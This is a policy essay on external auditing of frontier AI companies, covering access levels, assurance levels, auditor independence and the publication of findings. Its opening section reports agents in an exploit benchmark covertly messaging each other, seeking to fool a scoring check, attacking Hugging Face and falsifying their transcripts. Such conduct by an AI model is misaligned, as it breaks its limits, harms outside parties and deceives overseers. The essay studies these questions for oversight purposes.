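OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. One agent found that it could leave messages there by creating folders with long names, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board.

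Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have produced the correct flag for any task. They withheld them because they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool this check. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. But METR believes OpenAI had never switched the check on, which would mean the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

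OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR found that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, since hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't stop agents that already have them. METR could tell the two motives apart because it had the agents' unedited reasoning as well as a list of the systems they broke into.

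The investigation also found that the agents had learned to falsify their own records by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain false entries like this. All the ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, and they seemed intended to fool the scoring program rather than people. But auditors rely on such records to find out what a model did, and they could miss this kind of tampering if they assumed the records were accurate.

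### What METR could not check

METR had plenty of outside-the-box access but never got to use the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, so it lacked even black-box access to that model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't change the instructions or the task to see whether the model would attack again.

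The EU's powers might not have helped. Kwon and Casper found that the AI Act seems to cover general-purpose models only once a provider puts them on the market, and OpenAI never put this one on the market. Even if the act applied, a request for the same access as employees would have produced nothing, because the employees had none. The Commission would have had to demand that OpenAI restore the model, which the open-ended wording of Article 2 might allow.

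METR also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. OpenAI's own report does cover training. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. The finding about training may be the most useful one for preventing another incident, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

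METR could partly check for itself whether its data was complete. It picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It estimated from this that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't detect anything missing from both. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, the agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but it can't rule this out.

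The investigators' heavy use of AI is another weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but isn't confident that the investigators would have noticed.

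State officials can try to force a company to answer the questions that METR had to leave out. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, Axios reports. So far, though, OpenAI seems to have disclosed less under subpoena than it did to METR, which it had invited. California's lawyers have complained about how little OpenAI gave them in response to their subpoena, while METR, which had no legal power, received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. OpenAI probably had less to fear from METR, which had agreed to OpenAI's dates and wasn't preparing a lawsuit.

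## Model access, information and time that an audit needs

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. METR could work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without running the model behind most of them, because the transcripts recorded the agents' actions and reasoning. If METR had wanted to know whether the model would attack again, a few days of access to the model would have helped much more than additional transcripts.

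### The claim decides the access

Developers accept outside assessment in principle. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents such assessment as a way to confirm particular safety claims.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort claims by the evidence they need. Behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure its bias, but they can't establish that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during tests produces the same results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu think such claims need evidence from the model's internals, but that current methods are too immature to settle these claims alone.

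Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different resources help answer different audit questions. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's access to the target model, the number of queries or transcripts it received, and its size.

One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditing network was fairly large. Seeing more of the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs.

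In another task, a dishonest company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors were measured by the probability that they found a random dishonest response more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the final yes or no stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score and its hidden layers (the successive stages of its computation) raised the average to about 0.69. A company can easily swap a yes for a no, but it would struggle to fake the whole computation behind the answer.

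The remaining task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to internals, the auditor scored 0.90, slightly worse than with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92). With both 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, the auditor scored 0.98. If a company refuses access to internals, an auditor could apparently ask for thirty times as many transcripts instead and score almost as well.

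On kinds of lies the auditing networks hadn't trained on, the average score with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, extra access made the results worse. A real auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure. The other two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. In all three tasks, Goyal and colleagues had the right answers to train on, which a real auditor usually lacks. I wouldn't expect the exact trade-offs between data and access to hold in a real audit, but the basic finding that they differ by question seems safe.

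### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate model access from information and time. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box, much as in standard usage, except that they count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Information covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its own test results and its safeguards. The company might share anything from a bare assurance that its results don't conflict with the evaluator's to its full reports and transcripts. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

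Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator chooses |
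| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data; assertions about internal tests; how well safeguards perform | How the company ran its tests; tool and sampling settings | Breakdown of training data; full test reports; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Allows | Finding obvious weaknesses | More reliable capability estimates and tougher tests of safeguards | Testing the limits of a model's abilities and checking the company's results |
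| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 to those three standards. The Code doesn't define these levels, so the match is their interpretation, and they warn that best practice may not be enough to comply.

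AL1 gives evaluators more access than the term "black-box" suggests. They can switch off the filters and use a helpful-only model, which an ordinary customer can't do. AL1 also requires four weeks of access, but the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so some evaluations fall short of this "best practice" level.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the risks that remain. Companies have also provided parts of it before. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data, though that doesn't show that any evaluator has had all of AL2 at once. As for AL3, when they wrote in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. The Commission has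 since gained the power to demand such access.

Charnock and colleagues also say that the different kinds of access mostly can't replace one another, which seems to contradict the trade between transcripts and internals. For example, an evaluator who can query the model and has the whole training dataset could still easily miss a backdoor. The two findings probably differ because Goyal and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples of the lie they were looking for. Someone looking for a backdoor may not have even one example, so a larger random sample of transcripts wouldn't help much.

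### How much confidence an audit can justify

An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and know nothing about the ten others the company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. As well as deeper access, a higher level requires the auditor to examine more of the company and verify more of its claims.

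| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that need skilled elicitation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; decision records; interviews across the company | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules for this model | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
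| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and records; unannounced inspections | The company kept to its limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

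Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. Illinois's audit resembles the organisational part of AAL-2, because the auditor must examine internal controls as well as published documents. The audit may not meet the technical part, because the law doesn't say whether the auditor can run the model.

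In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be "at least" very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. The main obstacle is getting complete information. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs to know what all of the company's chips have been doing, and nobody has a reliable way to account for that yet. An auditor could also miss a small action with large consequences. For example, a search of the company's documents wouldn't reveal that an employee had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

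An audit's conclusions can become false within seconds if a company switches off a safety filter, so a high level of assurance requires constant monitoring. The information that would reassure an outsider is also often what the company most wants to protect, a problem familiar from arms control. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

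They also expected to have at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. By July, OpenAI's agents were experimenting with falsified transcripts, so an auditor who wants to rule out deception now has to consider whether it could come from the model as well as the company.

### What an adequate regime would include

These proposals, taken together, give a fairly concrete list of what an auditor of a leading developer would need:

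- The product with its safeguards and a helpful-only version, because the auditor needs to know both what customers can do and what they could do if the safeguards failed.
- A version that doesn't change during the audit and stays available afterwards, so that others can repeat the tests.
- Fine-tuning, to bring out abilities that refusals or deliberate underperformance might hide.
- Activations, to look for signs that the model recognises a test or is concealing something.
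- The company's own test results, including the unfavourable ones, to detect selective reporting.
- Training records, to find out which dangerous material the model saw and whether it had already seen the test questions.
- A list of internal deployments, because a model that only staff use may have fewer safeguards than the one on sale.
- Interviews with staff, to learn how the company makes decisions in practice and who wrote the documents.
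- Enough computing power to repeat tests and let the model work for as long as a real user would.
- At least 20 business days, and more for new methods.
- Renewed access after significant changes, since a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even if the weights stay the same.

European rules already support some of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code of Practice requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. Its examples include fine-tuning, tools and adjusting how much computing the model uses to answer. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) urged the Commission to clarify that its powers cover models with and without safeguards. He also asked for longer evaluations of models that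 pose systemic risk, because the draft left the duration entirely to the Commission.

The evidence is stronger for some items on the list than for others. Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model when other methods had failed, while tools for reading activations have a mixed record. An auditor who can have only one of the two should usually choose fine-tuning, except perhaps when the claim is about a hidden objective.

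### Checking a claim about biological safeguards

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous biological requests. The auditor must first make the claim precise. Say the developer agrees that "nearly all" means at least 99 percent, and that a request is dangerous if a panel of biologists thinks a full answer would help someone make a biological weapon. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

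Using only the public product, the auditor sends 1,000 such requests and gets 4 full answers. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of requests like these get through, so the claim holds for them. It may not hold for requests the auditor didn't think of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested.

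The claim is also about individual requests, and an attacker can make many of them. If each attempt has a 0.4 percent chance of success, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 55 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The developer could be right about the 99 percent even if a patient attacker can still get an answer.

Adding AL1 lets the auditor switch off the filters and send the same requests again. If the model then refuses 900 and answers 100, the filters had been stopping about 96 of those 100 answers. If a jailbreak defeats the model's refusals, the filters alone might let through 4 percent of requests, ten times as many as before. The figure could be higher if the jailbreak also disguises the requests from the filters.

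The helpful-only version shows how much the leaks matter. Four leaked answers in a thousand are a minor problem if its best answers contain nothing beyond a textbook, but even one may be too many if the biologists consider those answers expert help.

AL2 access also lets the auditor see how the filters respond, including the score they give each answer. Suppose the filters block everything that scores above 0.50, and 60 of the 96 blocked answers scored between 0.50 and 0.55. A slight rewording might get many of those through, which the auditor couldn't have learned from seeing only that they were blocked. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government testers additional details about their safeguards, such as filter scores and known vulnerabilities.

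An auditor needs fine-tuning access mainly if customers can fine-tune the model too. In that case, the auditor should check whether a little harmless training removes the model's refusals, because a customer could remove them this way by accident.

**Adding AL3.** Seth and Sankarapu use almost the same claim to illustrate how an auditor could use a model's internals. They propose three kinds of evidence alongside ordinary refusal rates:

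1. A probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt should trigger a refusal.
2. An experiment that alters parts of the model to find which ones its refusals depend on.
3. A comparison with the model before safety training, to check that the training produced this mechanism.

An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. For example, the probe would need to score at least 0.95 on examples it wasn't trained on, measured the same way as the lie detectors' scores.

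This could reveal that the refusals depend on one fragile part of the model, which would be worth knowing. But it would add less to the 99 percent figure than it seems to, because a probe could pass the 0.95 standard on the auditor's examples and still do badly on unfamiliar requests, as the lie detectors did on new kinds of lies. White-box access probably helps more by letting the auditor search for the prompts most likely to get past the safeguards.

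Suppose the auditors also have company records and interviews, and an engineer mentions that a preview version for business partners runs without the filters. Without them, the model lets through 10 percent of dangerous requests, compared with 0.4 percent for the full product. If a tenth of all dangerous requests come through the preview, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.36 percent. The claim is false, even though every test of the main product was accurate. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness".

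The auditor still depends on the company to list its products, and would need something like AAL-3 to rule out an unlisted one. If the company raises the filter's threshold the following month because legitimate biologists complain about blocked questions, the auditor has to repeat the tests before anyone can rely on the result.

The auditor could therefore honestly sign only a narrower claim than the original, one that names the products, the dates and the kinds of requests, and gives a separate estimate for persistent attackers. In checking this claim, being able to switch off the filters and talk to the engineer helped the auditor more than access to the activations, because the claim is about how often something happens across the company's products. A claim that the model has no hidden goal of helping terrorists would need a very different audit, and nobody yet knows how to do one that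 would settle the question.

### What deep access costs

The most serious objection to giving auditors more access is security, especially the risk that someone steals the model's weights. Access without the weights also carries risks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a record of which prompts get past the filters would be very useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

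Tlaie and Farrell classify the dangers of remote evaluation by how capable the attacker is and how much intent the threat requires. The dangers range from a government using an unknown software flaw to steal a model's weights to somebody accidentally posting an access key online. Many of the threats are mundane. Basic precautions can help a lot against accidents like the leaked key, but do little against a government attack.

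Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. But a person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that what they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A rule that companies share sensitive details only when necessary wouldn't resolve those cases, because the evaluator would need the details the company wants to protect.

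Audits also take staff time, especially from security and safety experts who are already busy before a release. Four weeks of testing can delay a release, and the model may change so much during that time that customers get a different model from the one the auditor tested. Testing earlier versions during training and then repeating the most important tests on the final one would reduce this problem but not remove it.

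The fees are easier to justify. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be a small expense for any developer large enough to face the state laws' main duties, though a young company with high spending and little revenue might find it harder to pay.

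### What secure access can and can't do yet

Structured access deals with much of the security problem, since the weights stay on the company's computers. Charnock and colleagues recommend adding precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, background checks and limits on each person's access to what their work requires. A single liaison and standard terms would save some staff time, since the company and the auditor wouldn't have to negotiate every audit from scratch.

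For the most sensitive material, the auditor can work at the company's site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this to remote evaluation. In 2025 they thought governments would resist letting foreign evaluators in without an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, so they suggested voluntary visits in the meantime. METR's work at OpenAI shows that such visits are possible, at least when both organisations are American.

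Security measures can weaken an audit. If a company's staff watch the auditors or log their work, the company can see the tests. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe, and the Commission can have some logging switched off. One compromise might be for a third party to hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of theft.

Privacy-preserving tools could make some of this trust unnecessary. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from whoever operates the machine, so an auditor could run secret tests on a secret model. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer run the tests on encrypted data without decrypting it. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove, for example, that its model meets a fairness standard without revealing anything else about the model.

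None of these is ready for a full audit of the largest models:

- Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried secure enclaves, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu think probes can already run in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, whereas full experiments on the internals of models with more than 405 billion would be prohibitively slow.
- Tlaie and Farrell considered homomorphic encryption far from usable with modern language models.
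- Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation to be practical at scale, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Even a perfect enclave would protect only the data inside it. The auditor wouldn't learn from it whether the company has another model elsewhere, and would still remember what the results revealed. For now, deep access to the largest models depends mostly on controlled interfaces, secure rooms and people both sides trust.

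## Auditor independence, secrecy and the publication of findings

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They had deep access to internal code and documents, and to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

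The evaluators accepted these terms for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future. But an auditor can see a great deal inside a company without the public learning much of it. Even an auditor who is free to publish everything can mislead the public if the company chose the questions or the auditor hopes for another contract.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial auditing had this problem before AI did. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and kept staff permanently in Enron's headquarters. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other services, so objecting to Enron's accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

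The profession largely supervised itself at the time, with firms reviewing one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring auditors.

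Companies still pay their own auditors, and the reform did not make audits reliably good. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Before 2002, though, nobody independent of the profession regularly counted these failures.

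AI auditing looks more like the earlier period. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to a Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

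Financial ties can take forms other than fees. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it depended on extensive free access to OpenAI's models. Goodfire makes tools for reading model internals, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but a firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

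Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and using standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would have to observe a waiting period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

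They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. One option would be to fund audits through a levy on all large developers and have a public body assign the auditors. A developer would then pay the same amount whether its auditor was strict or lenient, and couldn't replace a strict one. There is precedent for such a levy, since the PCAOB gets most of its own budget from a compulsory fee on public companies.

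Some of the paper's many contributors also have an interest in its recommendations. They work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, which would presumably get more work if auditing became compulsory. That is a reason to read the paper's case for more auditing with some care, but less reason to doubt its proposed rules on independence, because most of them would restrict the auditors themselves.

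### How recently an expert may have worked for a developer

The European Union avoids part of the problem because the European Commission chooses the experts who evaluate models on its behalf, but it still has to find people without ties to the industry. Article 3 of its implementing regulation requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as any contracts the expert had with an AI provider over "at least the 12 months prior" to the evaluation, though a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

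Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, criticised the draft of this rule as weaker than the rules of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and its rules also cover unpaid advice. The European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations of interest covering five years. Both agencies publish the declarations. The Commission's draft didn't require a declaration of interest, but the final text does. Both versions cover shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts. Uuk objected that the draft left out other ties, such as research funding and access to computing.

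Suppose an engineer left OpenAI 18 months ago and the Commission wants to appoint her to evaluate OpenAI's newest model. Her old job falls outside the 12-month minimum, though the words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back. A rule like the medicines agency's would still cover it. Under Uuk's own proposal, her past wouldn't restrict her before August 2028, because there are too few qualified people to turn any away. After that date, the Commission would have to consider her old job if she evaluated an OpenAI model, but not a Google one.

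Uuk's proposal is therefore more lenient than the final rule for the next 20 months. That seems defensible, since a three-year ban now could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Uuk also wanted to stop experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, so that they wouldn't soften their reports in the hope of a job. Article 3 has no such rule, and that omission is harder to defend. Oddly, the same regulation does have a rule for the outside lawyers and experts whom an accused company hires to read the Commission's file. They must tell the Commission if they join that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

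### Who sets the questions

An independent auditor can still produce a useless report if it checks only whether the paperwork is in order. Illinois's yearly audit could have this problem because it measures a developer against its own published promises. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to choose their own measurements instead of confirming the company's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a related worry about Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separately from its main safety policy. An auditor who checked only the compliance framework could miss a broken promise in the safety policy.

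OpenAI's four new assessors mostly have narrow assignments. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Under the November agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

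Apollo has the broadest task. Six of its staff will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether any have tried to during internal use. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI wasn't giving the access it had promised and had interpreted the scope as covering only part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more.

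Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how serious the dispute is. The dispute may partly be about timing, since OpenAI planned Apollo's assessment in two stages. But records of one training run can't support a conclusion about how all of OpenAI's models behave in everyday internal use. If Apollo doesn't get more access, it will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, as the nonprofit Nightingale expects.

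### What the public gets to read

In a 2025 study of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had committed not to interfere with outsiders' findings. An evaluator's freedom to publish therefore depends on its contract, and the contracts differ widely.

| Evaluator | What the public gets | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information |
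| METR at Anthropic, since October | METR's own assessments | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic approves | Potentially everything |
| Apollo at OpenAI, since November | Two reports | Confidential information, and staff statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
| Transluce at OpenAI, since November | Results for released models | Results for models used only internally |

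If companies can block audit reports, they can distort what the public knows even when every published report is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 audits find a serious problem, and companies block four-fifths of those reports but publish all the favourable ones. The public would see 50 favourable reports and 10 unfavourable ones, so serious problems would seem to occur in one audit in six instead of one in two. If companies had to announce every audit before it began, readers would know that 40 reports were missing and could take that into account.

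A redaction is easiest to justify when publishing the detail would itself cause harm, as with a working jailbreak, an unpatched flaw in a company's security, or a customer's private conversations. Embarrassment isn't a good enough reason, and under Apollo's terms OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. METR has a similar right at Anthropic to question a redaction publicly without revealing what was removed.

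Model architecture is a harder case. It is valuable to competitors, and Anthropic withholds it even from METR. But some new designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and written reasoning allowed METR to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public has a strong interest in knowing about such a change. An auditor could report it without describing the design, for example by stating that a new model writes down half as much of its reasoning as the last one and that monitors catch fewer of its bad actions.

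Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Regulators should probably get the full report whenever the law requires the audit. Otherwise the auditor is the only outsider who can judge whether the redactions were fair, and the auditor may want to be hired again.

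Under European enforcement rules, when the Commission accuses a provider of breaking the AI Act, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted case file if they keep its contents secret. A similar group could read full audit reports and tell the public whether the redactions hid anything important. The public itself has less access in Europe. Uuk objected that the draft regulation had no provision for publishing an evaluation's findings, and asked for redacted summaries.

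A public summary also has to state the auditor's access next to its conclusions. "We found no attempts to subvert the company's controls" could describe a search of every internal session for a year or a few hundred transcripts picked by the company. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know:

- which models and dates the audit covered
- how many records the auditor saw, out of how many, and who selected them
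- whether the auditor could run the model, and which versions
- which requests the company refused
- how many passages it redacted, and on what grounds
- which later changes would make the conclusion out of date

Auditors should be able to disclose the limits of their assessments without revealing trade secrets. Apollo says its reports will describe their limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess, and METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access at Anthropic.

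### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors learn a lot from a company's staff, who can tell them what to look for. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public in October 2026, has made such conversations look riskier. Of the three, Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Mikita Balesni was working on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and Jasmine Wang was a prominent supporter of slowing down AI development.

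Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. In September, a news site claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. While investigating the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

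The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firings. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR but did not specify what he had said. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission and had removed company secrets. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

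OpenAI says all three researchers repeatedly broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement saying its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The company denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

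Outsiders can't tell who is right, because a company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, or may be using those reasons as a pretext. The effect on audits is the same either way. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. If he could lose that job over how he did it, and his colleagues don't know what he did wrong, they have a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. He says some are now afraid to talk to outside groups at all.

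The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements partly do this. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can ask to speak to more people, but they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

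Employees now know the procedure better, but those with unfavorable information about the company may still have to share it through the company. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Combining these interviews with a written list of forbidden topics would protect trade secrets and let employees know which answers could get them fired.

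### Private auditors, public bodies or evaluators inside companies

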